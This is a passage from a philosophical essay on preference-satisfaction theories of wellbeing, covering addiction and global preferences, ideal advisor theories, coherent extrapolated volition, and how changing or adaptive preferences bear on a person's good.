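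It is also unclear which preferences are global. As Heathwood points out, this morning's injection is part of the addict's life, and the addict can consider that part as a whole. Things can go well or badly even for people who live in the moment and have no preferences about their lives as a whole, and for animals, which presumably have none either. Global preferences also should not always take priority. A man with a severe religious upbringing may wish that his life did not contain certain innocent pleasures, but it would be odd to conclude that those pleasures do him no good.

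The more serious problem is that the global version makes self-sacrifice impossible again. Comparing his two possible lives as wholes, Overvold's father prefers the one that ends early, so the global version implies that this life is better for him. The summative version is right about the father but wrong about the drug, and the global version is the reverse.

Parfit's other argument for the global version compares fifty superb years with an extremely long life that is barely worth living. If the superb years are worth 100 each, they add up to 5,000, and a drab life worth 1 a year overtakes them after 5,000 years. Parfit did not believe the drab life would be better. Heathwood defends adding up the years this way with a series of small steps. A hundred years at 95 each come to 9,500, and surely anyone would take them over fifty years at 100. Two hundred years at about 90 are better still.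 If we keep doubling the length and taking 5% off the quality, we eventually reach the drab life, and each life seems better than the one before. Anyone who prefers the fifty superb years has to reject one of these steps, and it is not obvious which.

### Wanting something and being drawn to it

Heathwood keeps the summative theory but counts only desires that are genuine attractions. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Justin Gosling, a man has been working all morning and longs to go for a walk in the country. Then a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who needs company, and he reluctantly goes to visit. He wanted to make the visit in the sense that he chose to, but only the walk genuinely attracted him. Psychologists have found a similar split between wanting and liking.

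If the addict is compelled to take the drug and finds nothing appealing in it, the +8 disappears. A genuine aversion to being addicted would leave −3 a day, so Parfit's offer is a bad one. If the injection does appeal to the addict, Heathwood thinks the drug is a benefit, much like a harmless cup of coffee that someone looks forward to every morning. He also doubts that the case makes sense as Parfit describes it, because it is hard to imagine someone knowingly getting what they strongly want every day without any pleasure. Calling it an addiction may also prejudice us, since real addictions cause distress or harm.

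The restriction to genuine attraction also explains the pizza case. Suppose the woman is drawn to eating the slice with a strength of 6 and to the thought of her friend enjoying it with a strength of 2. Giving it away scores 2 − 6 = −4, whereas eating it would have scored 6 − 2 = 4, so she has made a sacrifice. But if she would have felt guilty about eating it and loved watching her friend enjoy it, giving it away could score higher, and then it is plausible that she did what was best for her.

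Heathwood adapts another example from Feldman. At a museum, Lois overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs, and she agrees. She would pay more to avoid this than to get nearly anything else she wants that day. If choices determine the strength of her desires, overhearing the remark has benefited her enormously, because it gave her a strong desire that is satisfied. In fact she feels little about it, because she knows it won't happen.

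The restriction has some drawbacks. A being might try to win at chess, and succeed, but find nothing appealing about winning and not mind losing. On Heathwood's view, winning does it no good, and neither does anything else. He accepts this and compares the being to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. I think his position is reasonable, though anyone who thinks achieving one's goals is good in itself will disagree.

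A more important problem is that the theory no longer uses preferences as economists understand them. An overall ranking includes duties that people carry out reluctantly, and Heathwood's theory gives those no weight. Choices therefore become a much less reliable guide to wellbeing. The theory also moves closer to hedonism. Heathwood thinks that when people are genuinely attracted to something and believe it is happening, they take pleasure in it. If we add the awareness requirement I defended above, people benefit only when they take pleasure in things that are really happening. This view still gives the right answer about the experience machine, but a hedonist who cares about truth could accept most of it.

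Parfit's drug example refutes a summative theory that counts every disposition to act, but it has little force against one that counts only genuine attraction, which is the best version to have come out of these cases.

### Wanting to be badly off

The last objection is a paradox. Suppose a man loathes himself so much that his only desire is to be badly off. If he is badly off, his only desire is satisfied, so according to the theory he is not badly off. But if he is not badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so according to the theory he is badly off.

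Most real cases of self-punishment are not paradoxical. Heathwood describes someone who feels guilty about past crimes and takes a hard, boring job as punishment. Suppose the job frustrates desires with a total strength of 6, and the wish to be badly off has a strength of 4. The total is −6 + 4 = −2, so the person is badly off and the wish is satisfied. The case becomes paradoxical if the wish has a strength of 10. Satisfying it would raise the total to +4, so the person would no longer be badly off and the wish would not be satisfied.

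Heathwood replies that everyone has to deal with paradoxes like this. Imagine someone whose only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied. On any theory of wellbeing, that desire is satisfied if and only if it isn't. He does not claim to know the solution, but he expects it to solve the paradox about wellbeing too. One possibility is that nobody can have such a desire, however easy it seems to imagine.

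This reply is good enough to stop the paradox from being decisive. Appealing to global preferences or genuine attraction wouldn't avoid the paradox, because a man could want his life as a whole to go badly and relish the thought. But I don't think the two paradoxes are quite equivalent. The general one needs a peculiar desire about one's own desires, whereas wanting to be badly off is a recognisable form of self-hatred. A hedonist can say without contradiction that the man wants a miserable life, gets one and is badly off.

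## Does it help to count only well-informed preferences?

People often want things because they are mistaken about them. Someone with an undiscovered allergy, for example, may want a slice of cherry pie that will make them ill. The usual remedy is to count what the person would want if they were better informed, which would probably not include the pie. This is called idealising the preference.

Heathwood prefers another response, which leaves the theory unchanged. "Good for you" can mean good in itself, or good once we count all the effects. Suppose the desire for the pie has a strength of 4, and the illness would frustrate other desires, such as to go for a hike and not to feel sick, with a total strength of 15. Eating the pie scores 4 − 15 = −11, and going without scores 15 − 4 = 11. The summative theory therefore implies that eating the pie is bad for this person overall. It also implies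 that eating a pie one longs for is good in itself, which is plausible.

This response doesn't assume that knowledge would remove the desire. Smokers who know exactly what cigarettes do to them may want one just as much. It also doesn't require anyone to say how much information is enough. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) uses an example to show why actual desires can mislead. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage is doomed. The response covers this case too, because the marriage will frustrate many of her later desires, and a theory that adds up satisfactions over her whole life will count those frustrations.

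Idealisation matters more for theories based on the overall rankings that economists use, because those rankings can reflect people's mistakes. If the best outcome for a person is whichever one they rank highest when they choose, then eating the pie is best for someone who doesn't know about the allergy, even though it makes them ill.

### From full information to an ideal advisor

On the early versions of this theory, what is good for people is what they would want if they were fully informed. Following Sidgwick, Rawls held that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing people's desires by having them consider the relevant information repeatedly and vividly.

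But a fully informed self has different needs. The philosopher James Griffin thought he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him some now would not benefit him, because he had not trained his palate. Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, writing on the forum LessWrong, describe the reverse problem. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. The caviar is the more serious problem for the theory because it violates resonance. It doesn't appeal to Griffin as he is, just as opera doesn't appeal to the man who will never care for it.

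In Railton's version, the preferences that count are those the informed self would have for the actual self. Philosophers call this an ideal advisor theory. An advisor who loves caviar can see that Griffin wouldn't appreciate it, and can also tell the filmgoer to check the times.

The new difficulty is that nothing guarantees the advisor's goodwill. Heathwood imagines an advisor who finds the actual person's ignorance and poor taste so pathetic that he wishes that person ill, or wants him to have the caviar anyway. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why this is more than a remote possibility. If a man wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn what suits the man, not what is good for his neighbour. Likewise, if an advisor wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we shouldn't conclude that hard work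 is good for the actual self.

The obvious fix is to require the advisor to be benevolent, but this seems to make the theory circular. The philosopher Richard Arneson considered an advisor whose sole aim is to advance the wellbeing of the person advised. The theory would define a person's wellbeing by what this advisor would want for them, but the advisor would already need to know what wellbeing is.

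A less direct repair is to imagine that the advisor is about to turn back into the ordinary person and will have to live with the results. This gives the advisor a motive to choose well without assuming benevolence. Muehlhauser and crazy88 attribute to Sobel the objection that the advisor might still prefer to die, because someone used to perfect understanding might see an ordinary life much as we would see our own life after severe brain damage. But the advisor would be reacting to how much they were about to lose, which is poor evidence that ordinary lives are not worth living.

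Shemmer tries a different constraint. The advisor must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone the actual person has reason to trust. Suppose the advisor has converted to a religion on evidence that permits conversion but does not require it. He now wants his actual self to convert too, though converting would be unreasonable for that person. The constraint rules this advice out. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton's theory, but that what it identifies still falls short of what we ordinarily mean by wellbeing.

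### Can anyone know what every life is like?

Even a well-meaning advisor has to compare the lives open to a person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable, mainly because no single point of view seems able to take in all those lives.

Sobel's argument needs two claims. The first is that some lives can be judged only by somebody who has experienced them. The philosopher L. A. Paul makes the related point in *Becoming a Vampire* that people offered the chance to become vampires cannot know what it is like until they are vampires, so they cannot compare that life with the one they have. Sobel's second claim is that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias.

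Suppose a woman could enter a silent convent at eighteen or spend her life as a touring musician. Her advisor might try living both lives in turn. But if the advisor tours first, she will enter the convent after forty years of concerts and learn what silence is like for a retired musician. It may be quite different for a girl who has known little else. If the advisor starts in the convent instead, the same problem affects her experience of touring.

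Sobel thinks the advisor would do better to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, so that she can experience each life properly. But she would then have to judge the lives just after suddenly acquiring incompatible outlooks. Her memory of a nun's devotion may be nothing like the devotion itself if she also remembers decades of indifference to religion. She might also go mad after thousands of such lives.

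We could instead consult several advisors, each well informed at a different stage of life. The advisor with the nun's outlook may recommend the convent, and the one with the musician's outlook touring. We would then need a way to weigh their advice, and it is hard to see which advisor could supply it.

The philosopher Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, which leaves the chooser's tastes unchanged, with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Someone making the second choice is also choosing which sensibilities to have. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. The philosopher David Velleman, in an earlier criticism of Brandt,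 had pointed out that the same facts can be presented vividly in different ways, which may lead a person to want different things.

Rosati also doubted that people should care what their advisors want. In Norlin's summary, an advisor needs enough empathy to understand how tactless remarks hurt a person's friends, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by the advisor's wish that they be more tactful. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want them to. The philosopher Don Loeb thought a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that even the counterpart's wishes for that person might be irrelevant. This is a serious problem for ideal preferences because idealising can break the connection between people's good and their own attitudes.

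Defenders have several replies. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that an ideal advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, collects other replies. Anton Tupa denies that one must live a life to judge it, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Stephen Campbell would compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, as people do when they rank ice cream. Gwern objects that Sobel requires judgements free of error, which no moral system could provide.

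Gwern's reply doesn't save the theory of wellbeing. If an advisor's preferences are what make one life better than another, there is no independent fact for the advisor to get slightly wrong. When two equally informed advisors disagree, the most a defender can say is that neither life is better. That is tolerable for the choice between the convent and the concert tour. But if the same is true of most choices that change what a person cares about, the theory will rarely determine which life is better in the choices that matter most.

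### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question in 2005, in a passage that a commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes: why should it matter whether preferences are well informed? We make sure a watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery would be no problem. An objective list theorist can say that informed preferences deserve more trust because informed people are better at noticing what is good. It is less clear why information should matter to someone who thinks that preferences make things good.

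The best answer is that many preferences depend on beliefs. The person with the allergy wants a harmless treat, and the pie isn't one, so correcting the mistake takes their own attitudes seriously. However, this only justifies correcting false beliefs on which a preference rests, not counting the tastes someone would acquire by living a thousand other lives. If idealisation is worthwhile, it should probably stop at informed preferences and not extend to ideal ones.

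### The rational agent inside

Some economists use idealisation to deal with people whose choices seem inconsistent. Suppose a woman in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. An economist might ask what she would choose if she reasoned without error, and treat the answer as her true preference. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification. They argued in 2016 that it presupposes an "inner rational agent" with settled preferences, which the woman's faulty psychology distorts. But she may know everything relevant about cake and fruit, reason perfectly well, and still be drawn to whichever she sees first. If so, the economist has no hidden ranking to recover.

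In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli answers this objection and four others. He rejects ideal preferences as untenable. Informed preferences need only be accurately informed and reasonably consistent. He argues that preferences can meet these conditions whatever psychological process produced them.

His main illustration is a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this method, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices vary with irrelevant circumstances, the method can't determine which option is better, unless some of the choices are demonstrable mistakes. A choice counts as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, despite having information that showed otherwise, and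 would have chosen differently if they had understood. For example, the woman might have taken the cake believing it contained no nuts, although the label listed them. If she would otherwise have taken the fruit, the economist can set that choice aside. If only the position of the food affects her choice, the method can't determine which food is better for her.

Fumagalli is right that this method doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent, but only because it leaves unresolved the cases that purification was meant to settle.

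The second objection is that economists cannot reconstruct informed preferences even if people have them, because there are several ways to resolve a conflict between preferences. For instance, if someone keeps changing their mind about saving, it is unclear how much they would save if they were consistent. Fumagalli replies that people are rarely so inconsistent that nothing can be recovered. Economists can build on the choices someone makes consistently. They can also track people's eyes to see whether they noticed an option, or ask factual questions to check that they understood it. If a man will pay between $4 and $7 for a mug, depending on how a seller presents it, an economist can infer that he gains by buying it at $3 and loses at $8, but not whether he gains or loses at $5. This is a good reply for practical purposes, but its strength depends on how consistent people are. Bernheim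 admits that his approach may not distinguish well between options when people's choices are widely inconsistent.

The third objection, from Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, is that preferring one thing to another cannot make it better for someone, however informed the preference is. Fumagalli replies that the theory can also recognise other goods, such as the pleasure of knowing that one has got what one wanted. He adds that the disputed cases are hard for every theory, and that many cases are not disputed. He also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people more of what matters to their welfare. People with circular preferences, for example, can be led to pay for a series of exchanges that leaves them with what they had at the start.

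This last argument supports the evidential account rather than the preference satisfaction theory. If informed preferences tend to lead people to what is good for them, they are useful evidence of wellbeing, but it doesn't follow that wellbeing consists in satisfying them. Fumagalli objects that the evidential account applies only when people seek their own benefit and judge it well, and that we can't easily tell when preferences are reliable without relying on a theory of wellbeing. Both points may be true, but they don't show that the preference satisfaction theory is correct.

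The fourth objection is that "preference" is ambiguous. Some economists use it to mean patterns of choice, and others use it to mean mental attitudes. Fumagalli answers that different conceptions can suit different purposes, and that requirements such as consistency narrow the range. That is reasonable for economics. But whether Tony was better off at Pizza Bella Napoli cannot depend on an economist's purpose in studying him, so a theory of wellbeing needs a single conception of preference.

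Finally, Thoma suggests that preferences result from deliberation that starts from more fundamental desires, which would make those desires the better basis for judging welfare. Fumagalli replies that such desires are often vague, that theorists disagree about which ones are fundamental, and that a desire can be a starting point for deliberation and still need correcting. He also doubts that brain measurements could replace preferences, since the same brain process may underlie choices with quite different effects on welfare. These difficulties are real, but they mostly concern application and do not explain why a preference ranking should matter more to someone's wellbeing than the desires that gave rise to it.

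Fumagalli successfully defends using informed preferences in economics, but his argument gives much weaker support to the theory that wellbeing consists in satisfying them. He lets the amount of information required vary with the person and the choice. An official can use a standard that varies in this way, but the theory has to explain what determines how much information is enough. If people are informed enough when they know enough to choose what is good for them, the theory is defining what is good for people in terms of itself, which is the circularity Arneson identified.

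### Coherent extrapolated volition

Some people who want to give AI systems a goal have also turned to idealised preferences. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent system should do for humanity, given that people's instructions may be mistaken and any list of moral principles may be incomplete. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm later recommended ideal preference theories for a similar reason, arguing that human values are complex and hard to specify.

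In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. Roughly, the system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but might never agree about pizza toppings.

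Yudkowsky's proposal also covers cases where a person's attitudes conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Here the system has to decide which of Fred's conflicting attitudes to follow, whereas in the case of the boxes it only corrects a factual mistake and applies a desire he already has.

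Yudkowsky suggests several ways to measure how far an extrapolation can be trusted. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. As these grow, the system should be more cautious about promoting anything new, but should still take warnings into account. For example, suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecake.

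Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that ideal advisor theories are about what makes something good for a person, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is a way of finding out what is good for them, so it can tolerate some error. They suggest simulating several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with each other in a kind of parliament. No version has to remember every life, and voting combines their advice. But someone must decide which versions to include. If most of the person's possible lives would drive them insane, most members chosen at random would be insane.

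Different procedures for informing someone's preferences could well give different answers. Suppose a man is torn between his research and his family. One procedure first immerses him in the lives of great scientists, and by the time he learns about family life he is too absorbed in research to care. Another reverses the order, and he ends up devoted to his children, though he has learned the same facts. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he is content with this as long as the result is a nice place to live. But then we need to know what makes a place nice to live in, and the competing extrapolations may give different answers to that too.

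It is hard to find a basis for choosing between the procedures. The facts don't determine how much empathy an ideal judge should have, or whether a person should give up a cherished value to make the rest consistent. We could rely on people's present attitudes, but people may be torn about how to reflect, and their views on reflection may be as mistaken as their other views. Asking which procedure they would approve of after going through it is no better, because brainwashing that turned someone into a fanatic could also make them grateful for it. An independent standard of what is good for people would help, but according to the preference satisfaction theory there isn't one.

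The choice of procedure doesn't matter where all the reasonable ones agree, as they presumably would about Fred's boxes and the cherry pie. Where they disagree, each one gives only the opinion of someone the person might have become. Yudkowsky recommends a much more modest rule for people who want to help a friend, which is to extrapolate only as far as the friend would readily agree. Someone with a cherry allergy would probably thank a friend for the warning, but Griffin could reasonably refuse caviar offered for the sake of a palate he doesn't have.

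## What if a person's preferences change or adapt to hardship?

Suppose a woman wants for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday, but as the day approaches her interests change and she comes to dread it. Heathwood uses this example to illustrate what Richard Brandt, in 1982, called the fundamental difficulty for the desire theory. People may want something now that they did not want before and will later wish had never happened. The theory holds that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, so its defenders have to say which of her wants count.

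### Past desires

Staying on the ground seems better for her, however long and strongly she used to want to jump. The simplest way to get this result is to ignore past desires. But people often respect the past desires of the dead, such as a man's wish to have his ashes scattered at sea. If his family scatter them there for his sake, they must think he can benefit from getting something he no longer wants.

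Parfit drew a distinction that handles both cases. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence: people want the thing only if they still want it when the time comes. The woman's desire to skydive was probably like this, and the man's wish about his ashes was not. A theory could therefore ignore lost desires only if they were conditional. Parfit's own youthful desire to be a poet is a harder case. It was his strongest desire, and it was not conditional. He later lost it, and it is hard to believe that writing poems would still have been good for him.

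Dale Dorsey suggests that satisfying a past desire does benefit people, but at the time when they had the desire. On this view, if the woman jumps at forty, she makes her thirties go better. She may still refuse, because people care more about how their lives will go than about how they went. The dead have no future, so anyone who wants to benefit them can only make their past go better. In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner defends a similar view against the charge that it involves backward causation. The charge seems weak, because Friday's events can make Monday's prediction correct without changing anything that happened on Monday. The more serious worry is that the jump doesn't seem to make the woman's thirties go any better, since she would have looked forward to it just as happily if it was never going to happen.

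The philosopher R. M. Hare counted a desire only if it was about the time at which the person had it. He called such desires "now-for-now" and "then-for-then" preferences. The woman's desire in her thirties was about a later time, so on his view it never counted. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a stricter version, on which people benefit only while they want something, have it, and are aware of both.

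But suppose she stays on the ground and regrets it for years. Heathwood thinks it may then have been in her interest to make herself jump, and Hare's rule can't allow for this because her later desire is about the past. So Heathwood considers a rule that counts desires about the present and the past but not the future. If at thirty-five she wants something to happen at forty, she can't yet experience getting it, but at fifty she can know that she jumped. The case of Parfit's stranger already gave a reason to require that a person be aware her desire is satisfied, so this rule is less arbitrary than it looks.

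### Good times and good lives

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, separates how well people are doing at a particular time from how well their lives go as a whole. He takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, and in each period prefers the life they are then living. The numbers show how strongly the person favours each period:

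| | Life in youth | Life in old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Attitude in old age | 1 | 2 |

According to Bykvist, how well off people are at a time depends only on how they feel then about their life at that time. In this example, the person's wellbeing is 4 in youth and 2 in old age (the numbers on the diagonal), so they were better off when young. The answer is the same whenever we ask, and it satisfies resonance, because a period counts as good only if it appeals to the person living through it.

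Bykvist thinks that desires about other times still count towards how well a whole life goes, even though satisfying them doesn't make any particular time better. He imagines a writer who finishes a masterpiece and falls into a coma just before it is published, and he thinks the publication makes the writer's life better. The awareness requirement implies that it doesn't, and many people will count this against the requirement.

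He also argues against retroactive benefits. Suppose a woman dislikes her youth (−2) but wants the good old age that she will have (+2). When she is old, she likes her life (+4) and deplores her youth just as strongly (−4). If people benefit from a satisfied desire at the time they have it, both periods come to 0, so her life has not improved.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, replies that we are asking two questions. One is how well off she is in each period, and the answer is 0 both times. The other is how good each period is for her, given everything she ever feels about it. Her youth then gets −2 − 4 = −6 and her old age 2 + 4 = 6, so in one sense things improved. Moreno suspects that any remaining doubts come from merely hypothetical attitudes. A young man who loves grapes may not care whether his older self, who will dislike them, gets any. If the young woman does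 care about her old age, she might say that hoping for it made her youth worth living. But she would have had the same hope if she had been going to die at thirty. The good years that followed added nothing to the help that hope gave her when she was young, so Bykvist's account of how well off people are at a time is more convincing.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

The skydiver also has to decide what to do. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person in her position as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the group, using a weighted sum of their utilities:

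value of an option = (past weight × past utility) + (present weight × present utility) + (future weight × future utility)

The weights add up to 1. If she is unsure how an option will turn out, she uses its expected value, based on her present beliefs.

Suppose that, compared with staying on the ground, jumping has a utility of +10 for her past self, −6 for her present self and −1 for her future self. Equal weights give

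⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × (−6) + ⅓ × (−1) = +1

so she should jump. If the past gets no weight and the other two share it equally, the result is

½ × (−6) + ½ × (−1) = −3.5

and she should not. If the present and future always share equally whatever the past doesn't get, she should jump once the past has more than about 26% of the weight. All this assumes that we can compare utilities between selves, which raises the same problem as comparing them between people. Doubling all the past self's numbers would leave her preferences as they were but could change the decision.

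It is not obvious what could determine the weights. Brandt thought it would be strange for people to decide partly on the basis of what they wanted ten years ago, which amounts to giving past preferences no weight. Pettigrew considers a possible counterexample that Brandt attributed to Parfit and Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed, he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept.

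Pettigrew doesn't think this case refutes Brandt, because Bill probably still has his old values and terror is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Her values have really changed, so it seems fine for her to call a priest.

Pettigrew's own argument against Brandt is about sacrifice. In one example, Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to pay for Roshni's education, and wanted her to go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni is leaning slightly against going, and it seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish decide the matter. Pettigrew thinks people can be in the same position with their own past selves. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and studied hard at school so that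 she could support herself while she played. Then she lost interest in music, and her studies won her a place to read physics. Friends now ask her to join a band, and Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to what her past selves were working for.

He is probably right, but it doesn't follow that joining the band would be good for her. Roshni may owe it to her grandmother to go to university even if she would be better off elsewhere. If Blandine owes something to her past selves, meeting that obligation could be a sacrifice too. Pettigrew himself says the few constraints he finds on the weights are closer to moral requirements than rational ones.

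He also suggests, following Parfit, that people might give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values. This can't settle what is good for someone either. Her weights would shift as she aged, so the same jump could be good for her by her weights at forty and bad by her weights at sixty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also notes that people's current preferences already seem to include how much they care about their future selves. If a woman wants to respect her older self's wishes, a weighted sum may count those wishes twice.

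### Choices that change the chooser

Unlike Blandine's loss of interest in music, some changes in what people value result from their own choices. L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people's core values transformative. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He has close friends and helps to run an evening club for disabled adults, and he prefers this life to being a parent. But he knows that if he adopted a child, he would come to love it and prefer being a parent. According to decision theory, he should choose what he most prefers, but the theory doesn't specify which of these preferences to use.

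One reply is that the man considering adoption would keep the same underlying preferences if he became a parent. Someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, for example, may have wanted physical pleasure all along. Pettigrew points out that it is hard to say what the constant underlying preference would be in the adoption case. Another reply is that the man should ask which preferences he would prefer to have, but becoming a parent would probably change that answer too.

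Paul's point about becoming a vampire also applies to the man, who can't know what being a parent would be like for him and so can't give it a utility. He could treat his future utilities as uncertain and estimate them from how other people felt after becoming parents. Paul objects that the man would then be deferring to strangers on a question about his own life. Deciding that way may be alienating, but other parents' experiences are still some evidence of what his utilities would be.

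Even if he can't know which life would be better for him, there may still be a fact about it. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, asks what that fact could be if it depends on preferences that themselves depend on the choice. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to marry, and these numbers show how she would feel about each life:

| | Single life | Married life |
|---|---|---|
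| Her attitude if she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitude if she marries | 8 | 6 |

Whichever she chooses, she will prefer the single life. A theory based on preferences apparently implies that the single life is better for her. But she would be indifferent to the single life while living it, whereas she would like being married. Bykvist concludes that we should compare how much she would favour each life while living it. That gives 0 for the single life and 6 for the married one, so marriage is better for her even though she would never prefer it.

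We can't avoid this by appealing to her actual preferences. Bykvist also imagines a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. If his actual preferences determine which life is better for him, then whichever one he chooses will be better, which doesn't help him decide.

Bykvist's solution also makes transformative experience less of a problem for theories of wellbeing than for theories of choice, because the man's two possible lives can differ in value even if he can't tell which is better. However, it requires giving up the idea that the better life is the one a person prefers. It also implies that we can improve people's lives by making them like what they already have.

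### Sour grapes

In an old fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a lack of better options. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. The fox doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, or notice the change. Elster saw this as a problem for judging societies by how well they satisfy people's wants, because a society could score well by restricting people's options until they wanted very little.

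The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the point to poverty and the position of women. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and with no prospect of promotion. She didn't protest, because she accepted this as the way things were.

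The objection is that the preference satisfaction theory implies such people are well off because they get what they want. But neither example quite shows that they do. The widows were reporting on their health, and a woman can think her pain isn't worth mentioning while still preferring to be rid of it. In 2007 the philosopher Harriet Baber made a similar reply to Nussbaum. Jayamma put up with her wage, but this doesn't mean she preferred it to a higher one. She would presumably have accepted a man's wage if offered one. The theory is therefore consistent with her being badly off, because she lacked things she preferred to what she had.

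The reply is even stronger if only genuine attraction counts, because a woman who is merely resigned to her work then benefits from it only through what her wages buy. People who really have stopped wanting more can also be worse off than they might have been. Suppose a girl never goes to school and grows up with a few modest desires, and the strengths of those she satisfies add up to 20. With an education, she would have wanted more and reached a total of 60. The summative theory implies that missing school left her 40 units worse off, even if she never minded missing it.

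Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. A short teenager who dreams of playing professional basketball, but comes to love coaching instead, has adapted to his options, and he would be foolish to spend the rest of his life longing to play professionally. Bruckner's test is whether people endorse their adapted preferences. The coach passes, but so might a woman whose parents taught her that wives should obey, because she would judge her obedience by the values they taught her.

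Others worry that the label "adaptive" encourages disrespect, because an official who applies it to a woman's preferences has an excuse to ignore what she says. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating veiled women as dupes of patriarchy, because many of them see their constraints clearly and are striking the best bargain they can. Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar problem about disability. If a blind man says he likes his life, other people may attribute this to adaptation, and then nothing he says can count as evidence that they are wrong. These are good reasons to be cautious about applying the label, but they don't show that it is never accurate.

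### Learning, maturing, adapting and being manipulated

Suppose four women live in the same village and prefer it to the city. The first learned that she prefers the village by trying the city for a year and disliking it. The second dreamed of the city as a girl, but her preference changed as she matured. The third could never afford to leave, and adapted by coming to think that city life was overrated. The fourth's parents manipulated her to keep her at home, praising her whenever she spoke well of the village and turning cold whenever she mentioned leaving. All four like their lives equally and get what they want to the same degree. If wellbeing depends only on the satisfaction of preferences, all four are equally well off.

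The theory can draw some distinctions indirectly. If the third woman's preference rests on a false belief that the city is dangerous, a theory of informed preferences can discount it. Elster suggested that preferences based on experience tend to last, while adapted ones tend to reverse when the options change. If someone gave the third woman a train ticket and she loved the city, the summative theory would imply that she had been missing something. But the fourth woman might hate the city if she went, because her parents had shaped her preferences so thoroughly. The theory can compare her life with the one she would have led without their influence on her preferences, but that life might have contained no more satisfaction.

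These kinds of change also overlap. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people's choices change their preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, partly because people learn from what they choose. The third woman may have discovered real attractions in the village while she was talking herself out of wanting the city.

People judge a change in preferences partly by its cause. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests judging people's welfare by their original utilities if they have given in to temptation, but by their new ones if illness or parenthood has changed them. This is sensible, but the satisfaction of preferences doesn't explain why the cause should matter. Desire theorists could add, as Bykvist says many do, that only autonomous preferences count. They would then have to say which influences destroy autonomy, given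 that nobody chooses their own upbringing. They would also have to accept that the fourth woman doesn't benefit from a life she loves, which is hard to believe.

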